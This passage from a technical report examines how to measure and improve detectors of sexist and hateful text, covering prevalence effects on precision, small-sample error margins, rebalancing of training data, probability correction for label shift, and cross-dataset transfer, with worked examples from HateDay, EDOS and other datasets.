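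Real data can show a similar pattern. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a paper on commercial recommendations by AI systems, compares two sets of 7,763 failures sorted by stage. The sets agree 95.1% of the time, but kappa is only 0.29 because about 96% of each set falls in a single category.

Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa. It uses a different model of chance agreement and gives 0.96 for the two annotators above. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports that some researchers recommend AC1 for skewed classes because its estimates are more stable, while others reply that it measures something different and so can't simply replace kappa.

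In this example the low figure seems the better warning. Of the 50 texts that at least one annotator marked, both marked only 10, so a detector that copied one annotator perfectly would have an F1 of 0.33 against the other. Kappa can still mislead someone who compares its values for an enriched dataset and a random one, so researchers should also publish how many texts each annotator marked and how many both marked.

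### Forty biased texts in a test set of 4,000

If 1% of texts were biased, a random test set the size of the one in EDOS (4,000 texts) would contain only about 40 biased texts. A detector that found 32 of them would have a recall of 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 0.063, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, shows that the detector's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

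The EDOS test set has about 970 sexist entries, so the margin of error for recall would be 2.5 points. To halve the 12-point margin on a random sample of 4,000 texts, a team would have to label 16,000, nearly all of them unbiased. If only 0.1% of texts were biased, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four biased texts, too few to estimate recall usefully.

The false positive rate is much easier to measure because there are 3,960 unbiased texts. A rate of 5% would have a margin of error of 0.7 points. Comparing two detectors is also easier than scoring either one, if both are tested on the same texts. Baygin and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the texts that exactly one of the two detectors classifies correctly.

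Enriched sampling estimates recall more precisely than random sampling does, but for an artificial mixture of texts rather than the real one.

### A representative day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled a large random sample of tweets in *HATEDAY*, though for hate speech rather than sexism. They started with every tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, for a total of 240,000.

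Three annotators labelled every tweet in each sample, with 36 annotators in total. They followed detailed, prescriptive written guidelines and chose between "hateful", "offensive" and "neutral". A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people because of a characteristic such as gender, race, religion or political affiliation. An offensive one may contain insults or swearing but doesn't attack anyone on those grounds. The majority vote decided each tweet's label.

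All three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets. Most tweets are plainly neutral, so, as the kappa example shows, this figure is a poor measure of how well they agreed on the hateful ones. The annotators had to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 in training, but they trained on posts from existing hate speech datasets, where hate is presumably far more common.

Hateful tweets made up 0.7% of the total on average, and less than 2% in every sample. Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available detectors on the tweets and, for comparison, on existing academic datasets and HateCheck. The detectors included Perspective, classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and two general language models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

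The table gives the best detector on the random tweets for six of the samples.

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, random tweets (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% (±5.8) |
| German | 1.0% | 64.3% | 19.3% (±5.0) |
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% (52.9% in the appendix) | 10.1% (±3.5) |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% (±5.9) |
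| Nigeria | 0.3% | 65.7% | 30.9% (±1.3) |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% (±6.1) |

The margins reflect how few hateful tweets there were, from 31 in the Kenyan sample to 430 in the Indian one. (The margin for Nigeria looks too narrow for a sample with about 60 hateful tweets.)

Some of the drop from 40% to 9.4% comes simply from the lower share of biased texts. In Baygin and colleagues' example, average precision fell by more than half even though the ranking did not change. Comparing the detectors by AUROC, or on academic data thinned to the same prevalence, would show how much of the drop has other causes. Guessing would score about 0.7% on the random tweets, so the detectors did better than chance. But the low absolute score is still the relevant one for moderators, who have to work at the real prevalence.

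The language models' results are also hard to compare with the others. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score, so only four scores were possible. Coarse scores alone can reduce average precision. When Baygin and colleagues rounded the scores in their 1% example to seven values, average precision fell from 0.354 to 0.230. This effect may partly explain why the trained classifiers beat the language models.

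Other causes were specific to the text. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the sample, and on average made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. The detectors also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. They performed better where academic datasets covered the same targets of hate as real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples, but their performance did not correlate with the quantity of labelled data.

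Tonneau and colleagues conclude that people would have to check the tweets a detector flags. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would need to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant reading 5.1 million a day. If they read only 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most samples.

Those figures also give a rough false positive rate. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and the detector catches 80% of them, its correct flags make up 0.56% of all tweets. If it flags 10% of all tweets, the other 9.4% are false alarms. Dividing that by the 99.3% of tweets that are not hateful gives a false positive rate of about 9.5%. The 5% assumed in the worked example was therefore not too high for these detectors, even though most random tweets are harmless.

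### What this implies for sexism

Gender was among the most common targets of hate in the random tweets, along with politics and race, but it accounted for only part of the 0.7% that were hateful. If it made up a fifth of them, for instance, the prevalence of gender-based hate would be 0.14%, and only about 2% of the flags from the detector in the worked example would be correct. Scores from enriched datasets are therefore likely to greatly overstate how well a detector would find this kind of abuse across a whole platform.

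The results are weak evidence that gender-based hate is especially hard to detect. Tweets about gender were over-represented among the hateful tweets outside the top-scoring 1% in seven of the 12 samples, which is barely more than half.

HateDay does not measure how common sexism is, and none of the detectors it evaluated was a sexism detector. Its annotators would have labelled "I hate women" hateful, but probably not a backhanded compliment about women in science, which EDOS counts as sexist. Sexism in this broader sense could be several times as common as gender-based hate. If so, precision would be higher than the hate speech results suggest, although subtle sexism may also be harder to detect.

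The detectors also date from August 2024 or earlier. Current language models are much more capable and may well have lower false positive rates, but HateDay doesn't include them. Tonneau and colleagues have published the tweets, so another team could relabel a large sample under a sexism codebook and run current models on it, though the sample would still come from one day on one site.

### Gender preferences in Indian job advertisements

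Job advertisements provide a natural rate for a different kind of bias, stated gender preferences. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) mainly tests whether language models favour men or women when recommending candidates, using 332,044 English-language advertisements from an Indian government job portal. Of these advertisements, 1.93% stated a gender preference, with 3,065 asking for men and 3,338 for women.

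They counted an advertisement as asking for men if it contained "male" but not "female", and the reverse for women. This rule misses "ladies only" or a generic "he", and wrongly includes an advertisement for a nurse on a male ward. The 1.93% is therefore a rough estimate of openly stated preferences and leaves out gender-coded wording.

The rate also varies widely between job markets. In ArabJobs, 72% of advertisements targeted one gender. If the detector in the worked example kept its recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.05 on both collections, 98% of its flags would be correct on the Arabic advertisements and 24% on the Indian ones.

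## What rebalancing the training data can and cannot repair

The share of biased texts in the training set affects what a detector learns, whereas their share in the test set affects only its score. Training reduces the average error over all the training texts, so a detector can do well on average while learning little about a rare class. Rebalancing the training data can help the detector learn that class, but it provides no estimate of the share of flags that will be correct on real text.

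EDOS is mildly imbalanced between sexist and non-sexist entries, and severely imbalanced among types of sexism. About 24% of its entries are sexist, which gives a detector plenty of examples to learn from. But its training set has 717 descriptive attacks (insulting generalisations about women's abilities, looks or character), 56 threats of harm and only 47 examples of condescending advice. Kirk and colleagues chose not to even these out because some types of sexism are in fact much rarer than others, and they saw that as part of the problem. In 2023 the best system reached a macro F1 of 0.5606 on the 11 types, and the median system reached 0.4230.

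### Ways to rebalance and what they cost

*A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) reviews most of the usual methods. The table shows them applied to condescending advice, the rarest type of sexism in EDOS.

| Method | Applied to the 47 examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Keep only 47 texts of every type | Throws away 2,881 of the 3,398 sexist training texts |
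| Oversampling | Repeat each text about 15 times | The detector may memorise the repeated texts, and training takes longer |
| Class weights | Count each error about 15 times | Any wrong label also counts 15 times |
| Generated examples | Have a language model write new ones | The new texts may not fit the label, or may all sound alike |
| Threshold choice | Accept a lower score for this type | More false alarms, and only seven development texts to tune on |

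Class weights multiply the usual hard-label loss, −ln q, by a fixed number, where q is the detector's probability for the correct type. Focal loss instead multiplies it by a factor that depends on q, such as (1 − q)². A text with q = 0.9 then keeps 1% of its loss and one with q = 0.5 keeps 25%, so training concentrates on texts that the detector classifies poorly, but mislabelled texts are often among them.

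In the experiments that Henning and colleagues review, oversampling generally beat undersampling for neural networks, and adding generated examples tended to help more than resampling or changing the loss function. This ranking is tentative because the experiments used different datasets. In one study they cite, on recognising names in text, a model needed at least 25 examples of a class to predict it at all and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. Four of the EDOS types have between 25 and 100 examples.

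### EDOS scores since 2023

The table gives macro F1 for the three EDOS tasks. The first two rows show the best score in each column, so they combine scores from several systems.

| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the 2023 competition | 0.8746 | 0.7326 | 0.5606 |
| Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters* | 0.8819 | 0.7277 | 0.6018 |
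| Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult* | 0.9214 | 0.7421 | 0.5904 |
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt and no training | 0.7306 | 0.4543 | 0.3381 |

Scores on the binary task have therefore risen by nearly five points since 2023, and scores on the finest-grained task by about four. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the trained systems, perhaps because a simple prompt doesn't convey the boundaries between this codebook's categories. Current models may do better.

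Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o write three new versions of each training example for the five rarest types, with the type's definition in the prompt. Several fine-tuned models then voted on each test text. The paper claims gains of 4.1 points on the 11 types and 1.5 points on the binary task. The larger figure matches the table, but the binary scores differ by only 0.7 points. (The best binary score also came from another method, which adds a written explanation to training texts that a detector had misclassified.)

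A comparison with the same group of models before augmentation says more about rebalancing.

| Generated examples | Macro F1, eleven types |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5213 |
| All 11 types, with definitions | 0.5608 |
| Five rarest types, without definitions | 0.5601 |
| Five rarest types, with definitions | 0.6018 |

Adding three versions of every text leaves the proportions unchanged, so the gain in the second row comes from having more text. Adding examples only for the rare types produced twice the gain with about an eighth as many new texts. That is decent evidence for rebalancing, although the individual models gained less from it than the vote did. DeBERTa's best score, for example, was 0.557 with the rare types expanded and 0.543 with all types expanded.

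Alajmi and Pergola reweighted the loss instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and then added class weights, focal loss, balanced batches, threshold tuning and extra datasets. Together these changes raised binary macro F1 from 0.782 to 0.899, but raised the 11-type score only from 0.372 to 0.419. The extra datasets may account for part of both gains.

The rest of the improvement, to 0.590, came from using larger models on texts for which the small model's predictions were uncertain, with no change to the training data. The larger models generated arguments about each text in the roles of a linguist, a psychologist, a lawyer and others, and another model made the final decision.

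### Too few examples or overlapping definitions?

Detectors could score badly on rare types because they have seen too few examples, or because people can't reliably distinguish those types from others. Kirk and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations using their own results. The next table combines Khan and colleagues' figures on annotator disagreement in the test set with Alajmi and Pergola's F1 scores for eight of the types.

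| Type | Training examples | Test texts | All three annotators disagreed | F1 after rebalancing | F1 after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive attacks | 717 | 205 | 28% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Fixed differences between the sexes | 417 | 119 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Support for discrimination against women as a group | 258 | 73 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Encouraging harm | 254 | 73 | 37% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
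| Support for mistreating individual women | 75 | 21 | 48% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Backhanded compliments | 64 | 18 | 83% | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Threats of harm | 56 | 16 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Condescending advice | 47 | 14 | 57% | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Scarcity matters, since the three types with the fewest examples had the lowest scores after rebalancing. But it can't explain why encouraging harm scored 0.63 and support for discrimination 0.24, when they have almost the same number of examples. Alajmi and Pergola point out that to identify support for discrimination, a detector must distinguish endorsing discrimination from debating women's progress in good faith. The debate between models slightly lowered the score for this type, perhaps because extra viewpoints don't help locate a boundary defined in the codebook.

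Threats of harm seem to have both problems. The type has few examples, and the three annotators did not all agree on any of the 16 test texts. A threat can easily resemble encouragement to harm someone, which is a separate type with over four times as many training examples.

The scores of 0.93 and 0.97 should be read with caution. They imply that the system found all 32 texts of the two types with only three false alarms, although the annotators had mostly failed to agree on those texts. These two types account for more than four fifths of the debate's net gain in macro F1. Because macro F1 counts every type equally, one more correct answer on condescending advice raises it about as much as 15 more on descriptive attacks. The test needs to be repeated on a few hundred new examples before these types are considered solved.

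Results with generated examples also suggest both causes. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, adding examples of the rare types without definitions raised the score by 3.9 points, and including the definitions raised it by another 4.2 with the same number of new texts. A more direct experiment would cut descriptive attacks to 47 training examples and retrain the detector. If F1 for descriptive attacks stayed well above F1 for condescending advice, scarcity could not be the whole explanation.

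If two types overlap, more examples of each will include more texts that fit both. A team would do better to merge the types, rewrite their definitions or allow two labels. Oversampling could make the problem worse by repeating arbitrary choices between the two types.

### A merged dataset that kept its imbalance

Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, merged nine datasets on bias and hate speech into a collection of 202,140 texts. About 40% were biased, but only 4.3% of the collection had a gender label, and only 23 texts (0.01%) had an age label.

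They decided against undersampling because cutting the other classes to the size of the age class would have left almost no training data. They also rejected the easy method of generating examples by swapping one group's name for another's. In their example, "All Muslims are terrorists" repeats a familiar stereotype, but "All girls are terrorists", though also a generalisation, doesn't express any stereotype about girls. Swapping names would therefore produce false labels, a particular risk for gender bias because so much of it depends on what people already believe about women and men.

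The detector's F1 on age was 0 in every test. When Evans and colleagues removed the age class, the best macro F1 rose from 0.613 to 0.680. Most of that increase is arithmetic, since dropping a zero from an average of 11 classes would by itself raise the score from 0.613 to 0.675.

Some other small classes did surprisingly well. In a version of the collection that left out three of the datasets, gender identity made up 0.6% of the texts and sexual orientation 1%, yet both reached an F1 of at least 0.6 in every experiment. The researchers suggest that this is because texts in these classes use distinctive vocabulary. A few hundred examples may be enough to learn to detect bias with recognisable wording, but subtle stereotypes expressed in ordinary words probably require many more.

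Adding real examples from those three datasets, two of them on sexism, raised the number of gender texts from 3,182 to 8,615, and the F1 for gender also improved noticeably. But the added texts were in the test set too, so the improvement could partly reflect easier test texts.

### A balanced test of Chinese sentences

A 2025 competition on gender bias in Chinese trained detectors on one mixture of texts and tested them on another. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, had 4,172 biased and 21,418 unbiased training sentences, so 16% were biased. Their test set had 200 of each. The sentences came from CORGI-PM, Zhang and colleagues' corpus of 32,900 sentences. (The later paper's text says 329,000, but its table lists only about 27,000.)

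Wu and colleagues split the unbiased sentences into five parts and combined each part with all the biased ones. They trained a model on each combination and a sixth on the full data, then combined the six models' predictions by voting. This balances five of the training sets without discarding any text. But the paper is unclear about whether the binary detector used this method. In one passage, they describe training it on the 4,172 biased sentences and don't mention unbiased ones, while the abstract says they used voting for both detection and classification. The paper also gives no score without rebalancing, so readers can't tell whether rebalancing helped.

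The detector came second in the competition's detection task with an F1 of 0.720, compared with the 0.667 that flagging every sentence would have scored. Its recall was 0.990 and its precision 0.566, so it flagged 198 of the 200 biased sentences and about 152 of the 200 unbiased ones.

The next table shows estimates of how three detectors would perform if 16% of sentences were biased, as in the training data, and their error rates stayed the same. The winning system comes from *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zan and colleagues, 2025). The BERT model comes from Zhang and colleagues, who apparently trained it without rebalancing.

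| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1, balanced test | Precision at 16% | F1 at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.015 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

BERT ranks second on balanced data and first when 16% of sentences are biased. The comparison isn't fair, because BERT was tested on different sentences from the same corpus, but it shows that a balanced test can reverse a ranking. Balanced tests understate the problem of false alarms, so they favour detectors that flag many sentences.

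A balanced test, like other enriched samples, measures recall efficiently, with a margin of error of about four points for a recall of 0.91. It is much worse at measuring low false positive rates. Two false alarms among 200 unbiased sentences would be compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 3.6%, and precision varies greatly over that range when bias is rare.

Cheng and colleagues started from the same language model as Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Their detector first identifies a group and the trait the sentence attributes to it, then judges whether the association is biased and whether the sentence endorses that association. On the validation set, these steps raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.87. GPT-4o scored 0.82 with no training on the task. As with the debate on EDOS, how the model reasoned about a text seems to have mattered at least as much as the mix of training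 texts.

### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

Rebalancing also makes the detector's probabilities reflect the artificial mix of classes. If half the training texts were biased, a score of 0.90 does not mean the same thing in a collection where only 5% of texts are biased. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a simple correction in 2002, which *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) cites. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general formula for any number of classes, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives it for two.

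The two-class version is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a text is biased divided by the probability that it isn't. Let p be the prevalence in training and q the detector's probability for a text. Let L be how many times likelier that text is among biased texts than among unbiased ones. Bayes' theorem gives:

q / (1 − q) = L × p / (1 − p)

In the new collection, the prevalence is p′ and the correct probability is q′. If L stays the same, then:

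q′ / (1 − q′) = L × p′ / (1 − p′)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L, which nobody knows:

q′ / (1 − q′) = q / (1 − q) × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. If 50% of the training texts are biased, the prevalence odds in training are 1. In a collection where 5% are biased, they are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. Multiplying 9 by 1/19 gives corrected odds of 9/19, or a probability of 9/28 (about 0.32), so the text is probably not biased.

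| Score after training at 50% | Corrected for 5% prevalence | Corrected for 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Flagging only texts that are more likely biased than not therefore requires a cut-off of 0.95 at 5% prevalence and 0.99 at 1%. The correction keeps every text in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC or average precision on a given test set, and it can't fix ranking errors such as scoring harmless jokes above backhanded compliments.

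The original probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the texts that score 0.90 in the training mixture should be biased. Focal loss and other rebalancing methods may disturb this calibration, and Henning and colleagues list the effect as a question for future research.

The new prevalence is usually unknown too. A team can estimate it by labelling a random sample, or from the detector's scores on unlabelled text, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes. Errors in this estimate matter because a score of 0.90 becomes 0.32 at 5% prevalence but 0.08 at 1%.

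The correction also assumes that biased texts look the same in both datasets, and that unbiased texts do too. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) gives this as the condition for label shift, in which only the proportions of the classes change. The assumption holds well when a team has randomly discarded unbiased texts from its own data and wants to correct for it. It is much less plausible for generated examples, or for a detector that moves from EDOS to ordinary posts, because unbiased entries from hostile forums don't resemble everyday conversation. If the new dataset also follows a different codebook, the same text can receive a different label, and no adjustment for prevalence will correct that.

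## Whether detectors trained on one public dataset work on another

Adjusting a detector's probabilities for a dataset with a different share of biased texts works only if biased texts look the same in both datasets and both follow the same codebook. Two public datasets rarely meet either condition, so researchers have to test whether a detector trained on one works on the other.

Researchers use two kinds of test. In a frozen-model transfer test, they train a detector on one dataset and score it on another with no further training. This shows what someone who downloads the detector can expect. In a retraining test, they train a new model of the same kind on part of the second dataset and score it on the rest. This shows whether the method can learn the new task, but a good result is no evidence that the original detector works on the second dataset.

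### Four reasons for a lower score

Four things can change between one dataset and the next:

- the wording and topics of the texts
- the definition of bias
- the prevalence of biased texts
- the annotators, who may apply the same definition more or less strictly

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 classifies 1,000 texts, of which 240 are biased. Each of the other rows in the table changes one part of this example.

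| What changes | Biased texts | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1, biased class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 | 192 | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Unfamiliar wording halves the recall | 240 | 93 | 38 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| The new codebook covers under half of what the old one did | 105 | 84 | 146 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Biased texts are rarer | 35 | 28 | 48 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
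| New annotators mark another 372 texts as biased | 612 | 211 | 19 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

F1 falls to 0.50 in all four cases, but only unfamiliar wording makes the detector worse at the task it learned. Precision and recall help a little to identify the cause, but a narrower codebook and rarer bias produce the same precision and the same recall here. Real datasets also often differ in all four ways at once.

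### Waseem and Hovy's tweets

Much early work on detecting sexism used a dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. They collected more than 130,000 tweets over two months by searching for 17 terms that they considered hateful, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They labelled 16,914 of the tweets, about 20% as sexist, 12% as racist and the rest as neither, and asked an expert to review their labels. Agreement between annotators was high (kappa = 0.84), but *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) notes that 85% of the disagreements were about sexism.

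The search terms strongly affected the topics. Most of the sexist tweets come from arguments about an Australian television show. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) report in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that "football" and "announcer" were among the words most closely associated with hate, probably because of tweets saying that women shouldn't commentate on matches. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat any mention of football commentary as a sign of hate. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) recount in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that performance fell considerably when Wiegand and colleagues removed the words most closely associated with the hateful classes.

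A few people wrote most of the hateful tweets, though sources differ on the share. Yin and Zubiaga, citing Arango and colleagues, say that two users wrote 65% of the hate speech. Garg and colleagues, citing Wiegand and colleagues, say that two users wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and that one user wrote about 99% of the racist ones.

Both accounts can be right, because they count different pairs of people. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) could still retrieve 3,148 sexist and 1,939 racist tweets, 5,087 in total. Two users with 65% of these would have written about 3,300, which is more than all the sexist tweets, so one of them must be the person who wrote nearly all the racist tweets. The other would have written roughly 1,400 sexist tweets, or 44% of them. If a third person wrote another 26%, the two users with the most sexist tweets would account for 70%.

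A random split puts tweets by the same authors in both the training set and the test set, so a detector can score well by recognising how those authors write. Putting all of each author's tweets in only one of the two sets prevents this. Arango and colleagues showed that two leading models of the time had overfitted to the tweets' authors.

They also tested both models, without retraining, on HatEval, a dataset of hate speech against women and immigrants, where both scored about 30 points lower on macro F1. But the original scores had been too high, because one team had extracted features from the training and test sets together and the other had oversampled before splitting the data, which can put copies of the same tweet in both sets. Part of the 30-point drop may therefore come from correcting those mistakes.

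The definitions differed too. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines count any tweet that uses a sexist slur, while HatEval excludes language that is merely offensive.

Arango and colleagues then limited each user to 250 hateful tweets and added hateful tweets from another dataset. Performance on HatEval improved substantially. Garg and colleagues object that the new training data may have covered more of HatEval's topics. Because the researchers changed the mix of users and topics together, the improvement can't be attributed to either one.

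Detectors often do worse on datasets they weren't trained on, but not always. Yin and Zubiaga describe tests of BERT on four datasets in which macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. They also mention a detector that did better on HatEval when trained on a different dataset than when trained on HatEval itself. Its developers attributed this to better annotation and more data.

### One codebook for four collections of tweets

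In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) relabelled tweets from several sources under one codebook, recruited all the annotators in the same way, and balanced the training and test sets so that half the texts in each were sexist. This removed three of the four differences, leaving only wording and topic.

Their codebook comes from psychology, where researchers measure sexist attitudes by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women." The team gathered 941 statements, then removed duplicates and any that were too specific, for example to one country. Of the remaining 764, 536 were sexist and 228 were not. The crowd workers' majority label matched the psychologists' label on 743 of the 764.

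The codebook has four categories of sexist opinion:

- rules about how women and men should behave
- stereotypes and comparisons between the sexes
- justifications of inequality
- denial of inequality, or rejection of feminism

Survey statements are polite, so the team added a separate question about phrasing. A tweet counts as sexist if it attacks someone because of their sex, even if it expresses no opinion, but an insult unrelated to sex does not count.

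Samory and colleagues used Waseem and Hovy's data, Jha and Mamidi's set of tweets expressing benevolent sexism, and new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". Five crowd workers then labelled each text. The researchers hid the phrase from the workers because a pilot had shown that it made people more likely to see sexism.

| Source of tweets | Relabelled | Sexist under the new codebook |
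|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, originally "sexist" (called "hostile") | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Jha and Mamidi, "benevolent" | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Waseem and Hovy, originally neither racist nor sexist | 678 | 8 (1%) |
| "Call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |

Samory and colleagues conclude that most of the hostile and benevolent tweets had been mislabelled. Some clearly had, such as one hoping that a bus would hit Kat, a woman on the television show. That tweet is vicious but doesn't mention her sex. Others may fit the older, broader definition. Either way, a detector that reproduced Waseem and Hovy's labels perfectly would match the new labels on only 41% of these tweets.

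The team also tried a rule that calls a text sexist if it contains a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress". With the original labels, this rule scored a macro F1 of 73% on the three older collections combined. It did well because the sexist and non-sexist tweets were about different subjects. Perspective's toxicity score did worse than any other method on the tweets, since much of the sexism in them is polite.

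For a harder test, crowd workers edited sexist messages as little as possible to make them non-sexist. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". Other workers checked the edits, and the team discarded the 2.3% that still seemed sexist. The new test sets kept the sexist tweets but used edited messages for the entire non-sexist half.

The macro F1 of a simple word-based model trained on unedited tweets from the three older collections fell from about 90% to under 70%. Only the non-sexist half of the test had changed, so the drop must come from false positives. If the model found 90% of the sexist tweets in both tests, its false positive rate would have risen from about 10% to nearly 50%. The model had evidently learned much more about which subjects sexist tweets discuss than about what makes them sexist.

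Replacing half of the non-sexist training texts with edited messages largely solved this problem. It also slightly improved scores on the unedited tests, though within the margin of error. Before the change, the word-based model had treated "kat" as evidence that a tweet was not sexist, because many attacks on her had been relabelled that way. After training with the edits, its strongest signs of non-sexist text were general words such as "people" and "kid".

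Detectors did badly on the survey statements. Those trained on other survey statements reached a macro F1 of at most 72%, perhaps partly because there was little data. Only 228 statements are non-sexist, so a set with equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist statements can have at most 456.

The best detector that Samory and colleagues describe as coming from outside this domain was a BERT model trained on all the collections combined, including edited messages. It scored 63%. But they describe that combination as including survey statements, so this doesn't seem to be a true frozen-model transfer test. A footnote gives a cleaner result: a word-based model trained only on the older tweets, with their original labels, scored 42%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced test. The gap between 42% and 72% can't be attributed to wording alone, because the labels and possibly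 the type of model also differed.

### A Polish test with a control

A frozen-model transfer test is easier to interpret alongside a retraining test on the same texts. Gajewska ran both for the Polish misogyny dataset. The general training data came from BAN-PL, a collection of harmless posts and harmful ones that moderators had removed from the social network Wykop. The table gives macro F1.

| Model | Trained and tested on BAN-PL | Trained on BAN-PL, tested on misogyny | Trained and tested on misogyny |
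|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

Retraining recovered 0.185 of BERT's drop of 0.307 and 0.253 of HerBERT's drop of 0.323, so the difficulty of the misogyny comments can't be the only cause. The rest could come from harder comments, less training data or less reliable labels. Prevalence in the test set can't explain the gap between frozen and retrained models, because both were tested on the same comments.

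The control doesn't show which other difference mattered. The platform changed from Wykop to Facebook, the topic narrowed to one controversy, the definition narrowed from harmful content in general to misogyny and stereotyping, and the annotators changed. Because language models supplied most of the misogyny labels, retraining may partly have taught the detectors to reproduce those models' labeling patterns.

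The two frozen detectors also differed in their errors: BERT mostly missed biased comments, while HerBERT mostly flagged neutral ones. If the 174 test comments had the same mix as the full dataset, about 84 were misogynistic or stereotyping and 90 were neutral. The published scores then imply that BERT missed about 48 of the 84 and wrongly flagged 25 of the 90, while HerBERT missed about 23 and wrongly flagged 60. Both had trained on the same posts, so even the direction of the errors depended on the model.

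The reported training, validation and test sets add up to 1,041 comments, but the dataset has only 867. The training and test sets together make exactly 867, so the validation comments may have come from the training set, which would leave the test valid. If the test set was also used for validation, the retrained scores would be somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to close gaps of this size.

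Gajewska also tested two existing Polish safety classifiers without retraining them. HerBERT-Guard scored 0.686 on the misogyny comments and Bielik-Guard 0.632, both better than the detectors trained on BAN-PL. Gajewska suggests that training on a wider range of harmful content helps transfer. This seems plausible, but the classifiers also differ in the amount and source of their training data.

### Bengali comments and an unknown prevalence

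Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali*, tested transfer across languages. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on CORGI-PM, the Chinese dataset of stereotypes, and it reached an accuracy of 0.81 on the Chinese test set. They then ran it on 7,340 Bengali YouTube comments. It flagged 343, or 4.67%. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged comments and judged 36 to be biased. (A summary table in the paper gives 38% of 90.)

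Reaj and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the move from carefully selected sentences to informal social media. But 0.81 is an accuracy and 36% is a precision, and precision falls when bias is rarer. Suppose the detector caught 81% of biased texts and correctly passed 81% of unbiased ones in both languages. If about 12% of the Bengali comments were biased, 1,000 comments would include 117 biased ones. The detector would flag 95 of those and 168 unbiased comments, so 36% of its flags would be correct. The precision could therefore be this low even if the detector classified Bengali comments as well as it classified the original sentences.

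A detector like the one in that example would flag 26% of comments, but the actual share was 4.67%. Correct flags made up about 1.7% of all comments (36% of 4.67%) and false alarms about 3.0%. Other error rates do fit these figures, and the table shows three combinations of recall and prevalence that would produce them.

| Recall | Prevalence | False positive rate | Biased comments expected among 300 unflagged ones |
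|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3 |
| 0.30 | 5.6% | 3.2% | 12 |
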